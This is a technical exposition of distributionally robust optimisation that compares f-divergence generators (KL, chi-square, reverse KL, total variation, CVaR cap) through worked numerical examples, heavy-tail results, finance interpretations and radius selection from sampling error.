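KL also allows a proof that skips duality altogether. Take any Q and compare it with the worst distribution Q*. Since log(q/q*) = log(q/p) − ℓ/λ + log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], averaging under Q and multiplying by λ gives

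λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] − {E_Q[ℓ] − λ · KL(Q, P)} = λ · KL(Q, Q*)

The right-hand side is never negative and is zero only at Q = Q*, so no other distribution does as well. It also measures how far Q falls short of the maximum. The earlier Q, (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.55), gives the adversary 6.5 − 5 × 0.221 = 5.40, about 0.07 below the maximum.

Writing f for ℓ/λ and dividing by λ gives a formula that turns up in many fields:

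log E_P[exp(f)] = max over Q of {E_Q[f] − KL(Q, P)}

Buhai (2026), in *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes*, connects this kind of exponential reweighting to the Gibbs variational principle and to Donsker and Varadhan's 1975 work. The reweighting can also arise without an adversary. Buhai's planner chooses how to spread job opportunities across workers, with a fixed mean and a KL penalty for departing from the present distribution, and the best choice is an exponential reweighting of that distribution.

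The name Donsker-Varadhan formula often refers to the same relation read in the other direction:

KL(Q, P) = max over f of {E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)]}

Any function f therefore gives a lower bound on the KL divergence. If f is A's loss divided by 5 and we use the Q from two paragraphs above, the bound is 1.3 − 1.092 = 0.208, while the true divergence is 0.221.

### Half chi-square and the switch from A to B

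With the generator (t − 1)²/2, the slope of st − φ(t) is s − t + 1, so the best ratio is t = 1 + s, or zero if that is negative. This gives φ*(s) = s + s²/2 when s ≥ −1 and φ*(s) = −1/2 below that. As long as no ratio hits zero, the dual is

η + E_P[ℓ − η] + E_P[(ℓ − η)²]/(2λ)

The first two terms add up to the mean loss, and the last is smallest when η equals the mean. So the worst-case value is the mean plus the variance divided by 2λ, and the worst ratios are t = 1 + (ℓ − mean)/λ. For A at λ = 5, the value is 4 + 12.5/10 = 5.25. The ratios are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.2, so the weights are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55. These are the weights of Q, the example from the previous section, so Q is the worst distribution for A under the half chi-square penalty at this λ.

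B's worst case is 4.5 at every λ. This table compares A with it:

| λ | A's worst case, KL | A's worst case, half chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.33 | 4.31 |
| 12.5 | 4.54 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 5.46 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 7.34 | 7.03 |

At λ = 20, where a single trial Q could not settle the choice, A is better under both divergences. With half chi-square, B overtakes A once λ drops below 12.5, because A's extra penalty of 12.5/(2λ) then exceeds its half-unit advantage on average. With KL, the switch comes at about 13.5. The two thresholds are close because both generators have the same curvature at t = 1. The next term in the KL expansion is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by 6λ². For A that average is 45, since its one bad outcome is far above the others, so the switch comes at a higher λ with KL.

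The mean-plus-variance formula breaks down when λ is less than 3, the gap between A's mean and its smallest loss. At λ = 2 it gives 7.13 by assigning the loss of 1 a negative probability, while the true worst case is 7.03. Cutting that loss from 1 to 0 improves A, but raises the formula's value from 7.13 to 7.30. With the conjugate that is flat below s = −1, the value stays at 7.03 because the worst Q gives that outcome no weight.

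### A ball of fixed radius

The dual for a ball takes one more step. If Q is in the ball, then r − D(Q, P) is nonnegative, so for any λ ≥ 0

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_Q[ℓ] + λ(r − D(Q, P)) = λr + {E_Q[ℓ] − λD(Q, P)}

The braces contain the penalised loss, whose maximum we already know. Choosing the best λ as well as the best η gives

max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 and η of {λr + η + λE_P[φ*((ℓ − η)/λ)]}

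The penalty weight is now a variable to solve for. Equality holds if r is positive and φ is finite near 1. P then has a divergence of zero, strictly less than r, which satisfies Slater's condition for convex duality.

For half chi-square with all weights nonnegative, we minimise λr + mean + variance/(2λ). The best λ is √(variance/(2r)), and the worst case is

mean + √(2r × variance)

At r = 0.25 this gives A a worst case of 4 + √6.25 = 6.5. The matching λ is 5, and the worst Q is the same as before, but its penalty is no longer subtracted. The formula holds for A up to a radius of about 0.69. At r = 1.5 it would give 10.12, which is more than A can lose.

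For KL, the worst-case expected loss is the minimum over λ of λr + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], which has no closed form for A but is easy to compute. At r = 0.25, the worst case is about 6.70, with λ ≈ 5.6. Once r reaches log 4 ≈ 1.39, the ball contains the distribution that puts all its mass on the loss of 10, so the worst case is 10 and the minimising λ is zero.

B becomes the better choice at the very small radius of 0.01 for half chi-square, and at almost the same radius for KL. At r = 0.01, the matching λ for A is 25, twice the value at which the penalty form switches to B, because the ball form does not penalise the adversary for moving within the ball. The two forms can therefore rank decisions differently even when the penalty form uses the λ obtained from the ball problem. For example, with half chi-square and λ = 20, the worst Q against A has a divergence of 0.0156 and gives A an expected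 loss of 4.63. A's score is therefore 4.63 in a ball of radius 0.0156, which is worse than B's, but 4.31 in the penalty form, which is better than B's. The matching λ also differs between decisions, and is zero for B because reweighting cannot increase B's loss.

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and three co-authors proved the ball formula for finitely many outcomes in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*. Their version also lets the modeller impose linear conditions on Q, such as a known mean, and each condition adds one more variable like η to optimise over. Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, extended the result to any reference distribution, including continuous ones, and showed that the best λ and η exist. He also proved that the worst-case value depends only on how the loss is distributed under P, so two decisions with the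 same loss distribution get the same value even if their large losses occur in different circumstances.

Both results confine the adversary to outcomes that are possible under P. Kuhn and colleagues prove a version without this restriction. Its dual has one extra constraint, which requires η plus λ times the growth rate of φ to be at least the largest conceivable loss. KL and half chi-square have infinite growth rates, so nothing changes for them. For reverse KL the growth rate is 1 and the change can be large. At λ = 5, A's worst case under reverse KL is 5.56 if only the four observed losses are possible. If a loss of 15 is also possible, η must be at least 10, and the worst case rises to 6.42, with 46% of the probability moved to the unobserved loss.

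With unbounded losses, the worst case can be infinite even over a KL ball. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed that this worst case is finite exactly when E_P[exp(sℓ)] is finite for some positive s, so the probability of large losses must fall at least exponentially fast. Otherwise the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. Normal losses meet this condition, but lognormal and power-law losses, which are common models of financial and insurance claims, do not. The penalty form is stricter because it requires the expectation to be finite at s = 1/λ. For exponentially distributed losses with mean 1, the penalised worst case is 1.39 at λ = 2 and infinite at λ = 1.

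Hu and Hong note that other distances share the problem. Pinsker's inequality implies that a total variation ball of radius r contains a KL ball of radius 2r², so its worst case is infinite whenever the KL worst case is. A half chi-square ball is safer, because its worst case is at most the mean plus √(2r × variance), which is finite whenever the variance is. The problem is easy to miss in data, because a sample contains finitely many losses and the KL formula therefore always returns a finite number. If the loss is heavy-tailed, that number keeps growing as more data arrive.

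When the loss is normal under P with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL worst-case value is m + s²/(2λ) for the penalised problem and m + s√(2r) for the ball. In both cases the worst distribution is also normal, with the same variance and a higher mean. The two values match the half chi-square formulas but hold without any condition on the size of λ or r.

### Choosing the decision

The full problem also minimises over the decision x. Since the dual is itself a minimum, the two searches merge into one:

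min over x and η of η + λE_P[φ*((ℓ(x, Z) − η)/λ)]

For a ball of radius r, we add λr and minimise over λ too. The problem had a minimum outside and a maximum over distributions inside, and it is now an ordinary minimisation with one or two extra variables.

If the loss is convex in x for every outcome, the whole objective is convex in x, η and λ together, so any local minimum is a global one. For fixed t, the expression inside the conjugate, t(ℓ(x, Z) − η) − λφ(t), is convex in x because t is nonnegative, and it is linear in η and λ. Maximising over t and averaging over outcomes both preserve convexity. The ratio t must be nonnegative because a negative t would turn a convex loss into a concave one, which is another reason not to use the mean-plus-variance formula outside its range.

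Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, prove the corresponding result on finite data for every convex penalty on Q, whether or not it comes from an f-divergence. When the loss is not convex in x, as when x is the weights of a neural network, the dual formula still holds for each x, because the adversary's problem is concave in Q for any loss. The difficulty then lies entirely in the outer search over x, which was already hard without robustness.

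A and B are only two points, but suppose the decision-maker can split the stake, with a share x in A and the rest in B. With half chi-square, the worst-case penalised loss is

4.5 − 0.5x + 6.25x²/λ

This is smallest at x = λ/25. At λ = 5 the best plan puts a fifth of the stake in A and scores 4.45, compared with 4.5 for B alone and 5.25 for A alone, where lower is better. At λ = 12.5, where A and B tie, an even split scores 4.375. The best plan puts everything in A only when λ is at least 25. KL gives nearly the same answer, with a share of 0.19 at λ = 5. The λ at which B overtakes A therefore matters less when a mixture is available, since the best plan changes gradually with λ.

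The result is different for a half chi-square ball of radius r, where the worst case of the split is 4.5 + x(5√r − 0.5) as long as all weights are nonnegative. This is linear in x, so the best share is 1 when r is below 0.01 and 0 when it is above. A ball can favour a mixture of two risky decisions, but if one of them is riskless, it is best to put the whole share in one or the other.

How hard the merged problem is to solve depends on the generator. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and their co-authors worked this out for losses linear in x. Total variation leads to a linear programme, and the chi-square and Hellinger divergences lead to conic quadratic programmes, a slightly larger class that standard solvers also handle quickly. KL and reverse KL lead to problems that interior-point methods solve in polynomial time. When the conjugate has no closed form, as for the sum of KL and reverse KL, Ben-Tal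 and colleagues split its argument s into two parts for every outcome, apply the two known conjugates and let the solver optimise the split.

Hu and Hong found that when the aim is to minimise the probability of a bad event, KL robustness does not change the choice, because the best decision under P also minimises the worst-case probability over any KL ball. For a given radius, the worst-case probability depends only on the probability under P and increases with it, so the decisions keep their ranking. For example, a ball of radius 0.144 can raise a probability of 0.25 to 0.5.

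### The same formulas in finance

People who measure financial risk arrived at several of these expressions separately. Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced the optimized certainty equivalent in 1986, and their 2007 paper, *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, uses duality to link it to f-divergences. Written in terms of losses, this criterion is the dual objective. Someone facing an uncertain loss ℓ sets aside a sure amount η today and values the remainder, ℓ − η, with a function φ* that penalises shortfalls more than it rewards surpluses. The best η balances the amount set aside against the penalty on the remainder. Here φ* describes a person's attitude to risk, and the adversary appears only when we take the dual.

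The log-mean-exp is known in finance as the entropic risk measure. An investor who trusts P and has exponential utility with risk aversion 1/λ ranks gambles in the same order as a risk-neutral investor who distrusts P and penalises alternative distributions by λ per unit of KL divergence from P. We therefore cannot distinguish the two investors by their choices alone.

The KL ball gives the entropic value at risk, and a short calculation explains the name. Suppose we want a level v that the loss reaches with probability at most β. For any positive λ, exp((ℓ − v)/λ) is at least 1 whenever ℓ ≥ v, so the probability of reaching v is at most E_P[exp((ℓ − v)/λ)]. Setting this bound equal to β and solving for v gives

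v = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λ log(1/β)

The smallest v over all λ is the entropic value at risk, which equals the worst expected loss over a KL ball of radius r = log(1/β). Hu and Hong point out that the same expression appears in the Bernstein approximation, a standard conservative substitute for a constraint on the probability of failure. For β = 0.05 the radius is about 3.0, far larger than log 4 ≈ 1.39, the radius at which A's worst case reaches 10.

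Doubling every loss doubles the entropic value at risk, but it more than doubles the entropic risk measure if the loss is uncertain. In finance, the entropic value at risk is therefore called a coherent risk measure, while the entropic risk measure is convex but not coherent. This difference is why the penalty form spread the stake between A and B while the ball did not. λ therefore also has the units of the loss, so someone who switches from euros to cents has to multiply λ by 100 to get the same decision, whereas r stays the same.

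## Choosing the generator

The duality formula holds for any convex generator, so the modeller still has to pick one. These are the common choices, for t ≥ 0:

| Divergence | Generator φ(t) | Conjugate φ*(s) | Growth rate | Can the adversary drop an observed outcome? | Can it add an unseen one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | e^s − 1 | ∞ | Only in a large ball | No |
| Reverse KL | t − 1 − log t | −log(1 − s), for s < 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
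| Half chi-square | (t − 1)²/2 | s + s²/2 if s ≥ −1, otherwise −1/2 | ∞ | Yes | No |
| Total variation | half the gap between t and 1 | the larger of s and −1/2, for s ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Power, θ > 1 | (t^θ − θt + θ − 1)/(θ(θ − 1)) | (u^(θ/(θ−1)) − 1)/θ, where u is the larger of 1 + (θ − 1)s and 0 | ∞ | Yes | No |
| Power, 0 < θ < 1 | the same | the same, for s < 1/(1 − θ) | 1/(1 − θ) | Only in a large ball | Yes |
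| Cap on ratios | 0 up to 1/(1 − β), ∞ above | the larger of s and 0, divided by 1 − β | ∞ | Yes | No |

The Cressie–Read power family connects most of the others. It gives half the chi-square divergence at θ = 2, and approaches KL as θ goes to 1 and reverse KL as θ goes to 0. At θ = 1/2 it gives twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the average of (√t − 1)² under P.

The cap works differently. The adversary pays nothing as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/(1 − β) times as likely, and cannot go beyond that at any price. Neither λ nor r has any effect, so β alone sets the strength. If we put the conjugate into the dual, λ cancels and leaves

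min over η of {η + E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/(1 − β)}

This is the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of cases. With β = 0.5, no ratio may exceed 2, so the adversary puts half the probability on A's loss of 10 and half on the loss of 3, giving A an expected loss of 6.5. B is the better choice once β exceeds 1/7, where the cap on the ratio is 7/6.

Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, also describe a constraint that every ratio be at least 1 − β. The worst case is then 1 − β times the mean loss plus β times the largest loss, which is easy to explain to someone unfamiliar with divergences.

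### Dropping and adding outcomes

Love and Bayraksan classify generators by whether the adversary can "suppress" an observed outcome, which requires a finite φ(0), and whether it can "pop" an unseen one, which requires a finite growth rate. With the sum of KL and reverse KL, the adversary can do neither.

The slope of φ at zero determines how outcomes disappear. For half chi-square the slope is −1, so removing the last bit of an outcome's probability costs a finite amount per unit, and a small enough λ makes it worthwhile. The adversary drops A's loss of 1 at λ = 3, the loss of 2 at λ = 2.25 and the loss of 3 at λ = 1.75. For KL the slope is −∞, and every outcome keeps some probability as long as λ is positive. In a KL ball the three milder outcomes all vanish together, when the radius reaches log 4. These are the worst distributions at λ = 2 when the adversary may use only the four observed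 outcomes:

| A's loss | Half chi-square | KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1 |

Love and Bayraksan found the same pattern in a small electricity planning problem with six scenarios, each observed once. In balls of equal radius (0.92 once chi-square is halved), the chi-square adversary gave zero probability to three scenarios, while the KL adversary gave each of those three between 0.5% and 1.1%. The worst-case costs differed by less than 1%. When they treated the costliest scenario as unobserved and used reverse KL, the adversary gave it a probability of 63%.

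When the data are good, they advise avoiding generators that can drop scenarios, but they suggest considering them when the scenarios are poorly sampled or come from opinion. Generators that can add outcomes suit a mix of observations and expert scenarios. The advice on dropping seems less important than the advice on adding, since a weight of 0.01 is nearly zero. If the weight is exactly zero, however, the outcome has no effect on the score, so two decisions that differ only in their mild outcomes can tie. Adding is a bigger step because someone has to estimate how large the unseen loss could be, and that estimate can dominate the result.

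### Small disturbances

If a generator is smooth, with φ″(1) positive, then near t = 1 it is approximately φ″(1)(t − 1)²/2, apart from a slope that does not affect the divergence. When λ is large or r is small, the worst ratios stay near 1, so every smooth generator behaves like a multiple of half chi-square. The penalised worst case is then about

mean + variance/(2λφ″(1))

and the worst case over a ball is about the mean plus √(2r × variance/φ″(1)). Doubling the generator has the same effect as doubling λ or halving r. KL, reverse KL, half chi-square and the whole power family, as written in the table, have φ″(1) = 1, so for small disturbances they are interchangeable.

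They part at the next term of the expansion. For the power family this term is 2 − θ times the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by 6λ². It vanishes for half chi-square and is twice as large for reverse KL as for KL. A's average cubed deviation is positive, so a smaller θ gives a more pessimistic score until λ becomes small:

| λ | Half chi-square | KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
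|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.35 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 5.46 | 5.56 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 7.03 | 7.34 | 7.02 | 8.50 |

At λ = 2 reverse KL gives the lowest score, since its adversary has to leave probability on the mild outcomes. Total variation differs from the others throughout because its generator has a kink at 1 instead of curvature. Its adversary leaves the distribution unchanged until λ falls below 9, the gap between A's largest and smallest losses, so a larger λ gives no robustness at all.

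Switching between the smooth generators changes A's score by at most about 0.3, while lowering λ from 20 to 5 changes it by about 1. For bounded losses like A's, it makes sense to focus on λ first.

### Heavy tails

When losses are unbounded, the choice of generator can determine whether the worst-case expected loss is finite. For some generators and heavy-tailed losses, it is infinite for every penalty parameter λ > 0 and every radius r > 0.

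Lognormal losses under the KL penalty are an example. The mean of exp(loss/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the worst case is infinite too. Let P be the standard lognormal and let Q have density 1/x² for x ≥ 1, which has infinite mean. Under Q the logarithm of the loss is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so KL(Q, P) = ½ log 2π ≈ 0.92. The adversary can therefore make the expected loss infinite at a penalty of 0.92λ.

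A small radius doesn't prevent this. A distribution that follows Q with probability ε and P otherwise has, by convexity, a divergence from P of at most 0.92ε. It therefore fits inside any ball if ε is small enough, yet its mean is still infinite. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, prove more generally that small balls contain the same kinds of tails as large ones.

A generator's conjugate determines which losses have a finite worst case. The conjugate of half chi-square grows quadratically, so a finite variance is enough. The power family with θ > 1 requires the loss to have a finite moment of order θ/(θ − 1), which is the third moment at θ = 1.5. The cap requires only a finite mean. At the other extreme, the conjugate of reverse KL is infinite for s ≥ 1, so any unbounded loss has an infinite worst case, even if the adversary can only reweight outcomes that are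 possible under P.

Kruse and colleagues object to this argument for half chi-square because a finite answer can come from ruling out the distributions one was worried about. Around a lognormal reference, a half chi-square ball of any radius excludes every power law. The heaviest tails it admits are lognormal, with less than twice the reference's variance on the log scale. Someone who chose a lognormal model from limited data usually can't rule out a power law, so chi-square is too strict here, although KL is too liberal.

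Chi-square does better when the reference already has a power-law tail. If its density falls like x^−c and the alternative's like x^−d, the divergence involves the integral of x^(c−2d), which is finite if d exceeds (c + 1)/2. With c = 4, the ball includes alternatives with any d above 2.5. Many have infinite variance, but all have a finite mean. For thin-tailed references, such as the normal and exponential distributions, Kruse and colleagues recommend KL. Essentially every alternative with a finite mean has a finite KL divergence from an exponential distribution, so even a small KL ball around one contains some distributions with power-law tails.

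For the lognormal and similar cases, Kruse and colleagues build a generator that grows faster than KL's and slower than any power above 1. If the logarithm of the loss has variance ½, the generator grows like t · exp(θ√(log t)), where θ is a separate parameter from the power family's. At t = 1,000 and θ = 1.5 that is about 50,000, compared with 7,000 for t log t and a million for t². Below a threshold the generator is t log t. The resulting ball can include power laws with a finite moment of order θ. For lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull references, they prove that the worst-case expected loss over the ball is finite, so the ball excludes every alternative with an infinite mean.

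They tested the new generator on a Weibull distribution fitted to a solar flare, a calculation relevant to spacecraft crew safety. The worst case was infinite under KL but finite under the new generator. However, different pairs of θ and radius gave the same worst case, so the user has to judge how heavy a tail is plausible. The generator also has to suit the reference distribution, which makes it hard to use when nobody knows the shape of the tail.

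*Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) replaces the expected loss with a risk measure, for a decision-maker who also doubts P. One generator, φ₁, defines the risk measure and another, φ₂, defines the ball. The two generators have to suit each other as well as P. Suppose P is normal and φ₁ gives the entropic risk measure. A KL ball around P contains power laws with finite variance, and the entropic risk of a power law is infinite, so the worst-case entropic risk over the ball is infinite even though the worst expected loss is finite. A half chi-square ball avoids this.

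Jin and colleagues construct new φ₂ generators for the conditional value at risk and the entropic risk measure, in cases where the standard divergences are inadequate. They use convex duality to keep the problem tractable, and suggest learning both generators by questioning the decision-maker. Separating the generators is useful because φ₁ describes risk preference, while φ₂ describes doubt about a model, which data can inform.

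Another response is to look at the loss before choosing the divergence. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, measure the distance between Q and P by the largest gap between the averages of a test function under Q and under P, where the set of test functions is tailored to the decision problem. Their method covers a class of heavy-tailed losses and did well on inventory problems with heavy-tailed demand.

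### The case for KL

KL's most familiar advantage is that we can solve for η by hand, whereas other generators usually need a numerical search. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, study the mirror-image problem, where a learner picks a distribution over models to minimise average loss plus a divergence penalty. They call the corresponding constant a critical bottleneck for many generators and derive a differential equation to approximate it. With a finite data set this difficulty is minor, because the search is over one number and the average ratio falls steadily as η rises.

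The deeper reasons concern decisions that unfold in stages. Suppose the outcome has two parts, one revealed today and one tomorrow. The density ratio of the whole is the product of the ratios of the parts, so its logarithm is a sum, and averaging under Q gives the chain rule:

KL(Q, P) = KL(Q₁, P₁) + E_Q₁[KL(Q₂, P₂)]

Q₁ and P₁ are the distributions of today's outcome, and Q₂ and P₂ are the distributions of tomorrow's outcome given today's. With a KL penalty, the adversary's problem therefore splits by stage. We can compute the log-mean-exp of tomorrow's loss for each outcome today, treat those values as today's losses, and take the log-mean-exp again. This gives the same answer as solving both stages together.

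Suppose a fair coin today decides whether A's loss will come from the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 10, with equal chances within each pair. At λ = 5 the KL scores of the pairs are 1.52 and 7.64, and combining them gives 5.46, the same as the one-step calculation. With half chi-square, the two-step calculation gives 5.59 and the one-step calculation gives 5.25. If the pairs are instead 1 and 10, and 2 and 3, the two-step half chi-square score is 5.65.

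This can lead to plans that people later regret. Take the conditional value at risk with β = 0.5 and a decision C that loses 1.9 if the coin lands well and 9.9 if it lands badly. Before the toss, A scores 6.5 and C scores 9.9, so the planner picks A, knowing that C will score better after either result. After a good toss A scores 2 and C scores 1.9, and after a bad one A scores 10 and C scores 9.9.

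*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. It considers risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss, respond to every possible loss and give the same result in one step as stage by stage. Under the usual conditions (a sure extra loss adds its own amount, and larger losses never score lower), the only such measures are the entropic risk measure and its limits, the mean and the worst case. If we also require convexity, this is exactly the KL penalty form. The mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures that qualify, so the worst-case expectation over a KL ball of moderate radius is not time consistent, although the KL penalty form is.

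One can get around the theorem by defining the score working backwards through the stages. This is consistent by construction with any generator, but the score then depends on when information arrives, as with the 5.59 and 5.65 above. Neither consistency across stages nor the timing of information matters for a one-off decision.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) gives a different derivation of KL. He starts with a broad class of preferences in which people guard against the worst Q subject to some convex penalty. He then adds Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two actions have the same result outside some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. If at least three separate events matter to the person, the penalty must be a multiple of KL.

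The principle implies that we can rank actions by the average under P of some increasing function of the loss. The broad class implies that adding a constant to every loss leaves the ranking unchanged. The function must therefore be linear or exponential, and the exponential gives the log-mean-exp.

Half chi-square violates the principle. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely and λ = 5. Plan F loses 0 and 4 in the first two outcomes, and plan G loses 2.5 in both. If both plans lose 0 in the other two outcomes, F scores 1.30 and G scores 1.41, so F is better. If both lose 6 there instead, F scores 4.60 and G scores 4.56, so G is better. Under KL, F is better in both cases, because the outcomes where the plans lose the same amount add equally to each plan's average of exponentials.

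The weight this deserves depends on whether one accepts the sure-thing principle. The classic evidence that people don't is the one-urn version of Ellsberg's experiment, in which many prefer betting on red to betting on yellow but reverse their choice when black also wins in both bets. The experiment doesn't favour another generator. If the reference P gives each colour probability one third, the red and yellow bets have the same loss distribution under P, so every f-divergence penalty gives them the same value. To reproduce the preference, the modeller has to prevent the adversary from changing the share of red balls.

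### The case for the alternatives

Reverse KL has the strongest statistical justification. Kuhn and colleagues describe results on using the worst-case expected loss as an upper confidence bound on the true expected loss. If the confidence level is fixed and the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations, the reverse KL ball gives the least conservative bound for large N. A broader class of f-divergences has similar guarantees, as we would expect when the disturbances are small. Reverse KL also gives the least conservative bound if the radius stays fixed and the error probability shrinks like exp(−rN). This result is more distinctive because the balls stay large enough for the generators to differ. However, it assumes independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which may not hold if the modeller is worried that next year's demand will be different.

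Half chi-square and the cap are safer than KL with heavy-tailed losses, and easier to explain. A manager can judge the mean plus a multiple of the variance, or the average of the worst tenth of cases, more readily than a log-mean-exp. KL can give too much weight to one extreme observation, because its weights grow exponentially with the loss. At λ = 1, an observation with a loss of 30 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a loss of 20. If the 30 is a recording error, the decision depends almost entirely on that error. Under half chi-square, the two weights differ by the gap in losses divided by λ, times the original probability, as long as the lower loss keeps some weight.

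Direct comparisons of generators are scarce. In a numerical example, Daunas and colleagues found that Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon penalties (the latter averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint) outperformed KL and reverse KL. Their penalty restrains a learner, whereas the penalty in robust optimisation restrains an adversary, so the result applies there only loosely.

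## Setting the strength of the robustness

After choosing a generator, the modeller still has to set either the radius r of a divergence ball or the penalty weight λ. For a single decision, it hardly matters which one they use, because every radius has a matching λ for which the adversary chooses the same worst-case distribution.

### Fixed radius or fixed penalty weight

The two forms ranked A and B differently at some settings, and they can also disagree when both decisions are risky. This example leaves out B, which would beat the other decisions, and adds decision D, which loses 4.2 in the first two outcomes and 6.2 in the other two. All figures use half chi-square.

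| Decision | Mean | Variance | Penalty form, λ = 5 | Ball, r = 0.25 | λ that matches the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12.5 | 5.25 | 6.50 | 5 |
| D | 5.2 | 1 | 5.30 | 5.91 | 1.41 |

Decision A is best by a small margin in the penalty form, and D is best by a large margin in the ball form. With a penalty of 5 per unit of divergence, the adversary goes to a divergence of 0.25 against A but only 0.02 against D, because D's losses vary so little. In the ball form, it can go to 0.25 against either decision.

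The size of the stakes can also affect the ranking. If every loss rises by 5%, every ball value also rises by 5% and D stays ahead, but in the penalty form the ranking flips, with A at 5.58 and D at 5.57. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, mixing both gambles with a sure loss of zero cannot reverse a preference. This rules out the flip, because going back to the smaller stakes amounts to such a mixture.

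Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini relaxed that condition in a 2006 article on what economists now call variational preferences. They let the ranking change when the proportions of the mixture change, but not when only the sure amount in it changes. Someone who meets this and the remaining conditions behaves as if facing an adversary who pays a cost c(Q) for choosing Q:

score of a loss ℓ = max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] − c(Q) }

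The ambiguity penalty c is convex and equals zero for at least one distribution. A ball constraint corresponds to a penalty of zero inside the ball and infinity outside it, while the penalty form uses c(Q) = λ · D(Q, P). The theory also allows penalties between these two.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into macroeconomics, rely heavily on the penalty form with KL, partly because their problems run over many periods. A planner with a single KL budget for the whole future must track how much of the budget the adversary has left, which adds a variable to an already large problem. With a penalty, λ stays the same in every period. The penalty form can also be rewritten as a risk-sensitive control problem, which engineers already knew how to solve.

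They give up less than the A and D example suggests. With Turmuhambetova and Williams, they showed that the two forms lead to the same best decision if λ is chosen to match the ball at that decision. The result requires convexity, which mixing options provides. If the decision-maker can split the stake between A and D, the best plan for the ball of radius 0.25 puts 3.4% in A. The matching λ is 1.49, and the penalty form with that λ also puts 3.4% in A. But the matching λ depends on the available options, and adding a better decision would change it.

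I think the choice of form should depend on which parameter is easier to justify, and in the statistical results that is nearly always the radius.

### A radius from sampling error

Suppose each of A's four outcomes has now turned up 25 times in n = 100 observations, so P is still uniform but rests on more evidence. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and their co-authors choose r so that the ball contains the whole true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains how to calculate this r. For large n, the divergence of the true distribution from the observed frequencies, multiplied by 2n/φ″(1), follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of probabilities that can vary freely, here three because the four must add up to 1. The 95% quantile is 7.81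 and φ″(1) = 1 for half chi-square, so r = 7.81/200 = 0.039. A's worst expected loss over that ball is 4 + √(2 × 0.039 × 12.5) = 4.99.

If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst case is an upper bound on the true expected loss of every decision. The bound can also hold when the true distribution lies outside the ball, because only errors that change the expected loss can break it. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.15, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.25, their divergence from P is 0.12, three times the radius, but A's expected loss under them is exactly 4.

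In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) therefore aim to cover a single number, the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under the true distribution. This takes one degree of freedom, so the quantile falls to 3.84, the radius to 0.019 and A's bound to 4.69.

A short argument from Namkoong and Duchi, in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, shows why this is enough. Write the adversary's weight on observation i as 1/n + uᵢ. The uᵢ add up to zero, so the expected loss is the mean plus the sum of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − mean). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is largest when uᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − mean, and its largest value is the familiar √(2r × variance). So while no weight turns negative, the adversary only moves along one line, the one set by the losses. Putting r = ρ/(2n), where ρ is the chi-square quantile, gives

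worst case = mean + √ρ × standard deviation/√n

With ρ = 3.84 the multiplier is 1.96, and the formula gives the usual upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For a fixed decision, the central limit theorem justifies this limit in large samples. Duchi and colleagues show that if one decision is uniquely best, the error in the estimated optimal value is, to leading order, the error in the estimated objective at that decision.

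Their interval has two ends. Someone who only wants an upper bound can use the 90% quantile, 2.71, and still have 95% coverage on that side. B, which loses 4.5 for certain, stays ahead of A until A's radius falls below 0.01:

| What the radius should cover | Quantile | r at n = 100 | A's bound | Observations needed before A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution | 7.81 | 0.039 | 4.99 | 391 |
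| The optimal value, from both sides | 3.84 | 0.019 | 4.69 | 193 |
| The optimal value, from above | 2.71 | 0.014 | 4.58 | 136 |

The last column assumes that the four frequencies stay equal. The difference grows with the number of outcomes. With fifty possible demand levels, covering the whole distribution requires 49 degrees of freedom and a margin of about 8.1 standard errors instead of 1.96.

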